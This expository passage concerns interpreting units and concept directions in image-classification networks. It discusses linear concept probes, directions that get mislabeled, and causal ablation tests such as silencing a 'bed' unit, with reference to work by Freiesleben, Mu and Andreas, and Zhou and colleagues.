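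A researcher can also look for a direction that combines many units. Freiesleben describes a method that trains a linear classifier on a layer's activations to separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. The classifier gives a direction for the concept, and the researcher checks whether moving the activations along it changes the prediction. If other units respond to burritos but not to dogs, a direction for dogs can subtract their activations to cancel the burrito part of the mixed channel.

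Directions can get the wrong name too. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the example pictures, a direction meant for "basketball" may represent "orange" instead. The method also can't find a concept unless someone has collected pictures of it.

Mu and Andreas acknowledge that naming single units misses concepts spread over several units. But they see an advantage in studying the network's own units, because it avoids the debate over how complex a classifier trained on them may be. A powerful enough classifier might learn a concept itself rather than find it in the network.

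Explanations can also remain based on single units, but only on units that pass a causal test. Freiesleben says he would be convinced by a network whose units are active for human concepts, if removing those units also removed the concepts' role in prediction. The test should remove units with the same name together as well as one at a time, because they may be redundant. It should also measure the effect on classes unrelated to the name, to detect a second meaning.

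The bed unit studied by Zhou and colleagues passes part of this test, since silencing it lowered accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms, where one would expect beds to matter. Silencing it had only a small effect on overall accuracy, but that doesn't rule out a large loss in an unrelated class, so a researcher would have to check each of the other classes before trusting the name "bed".
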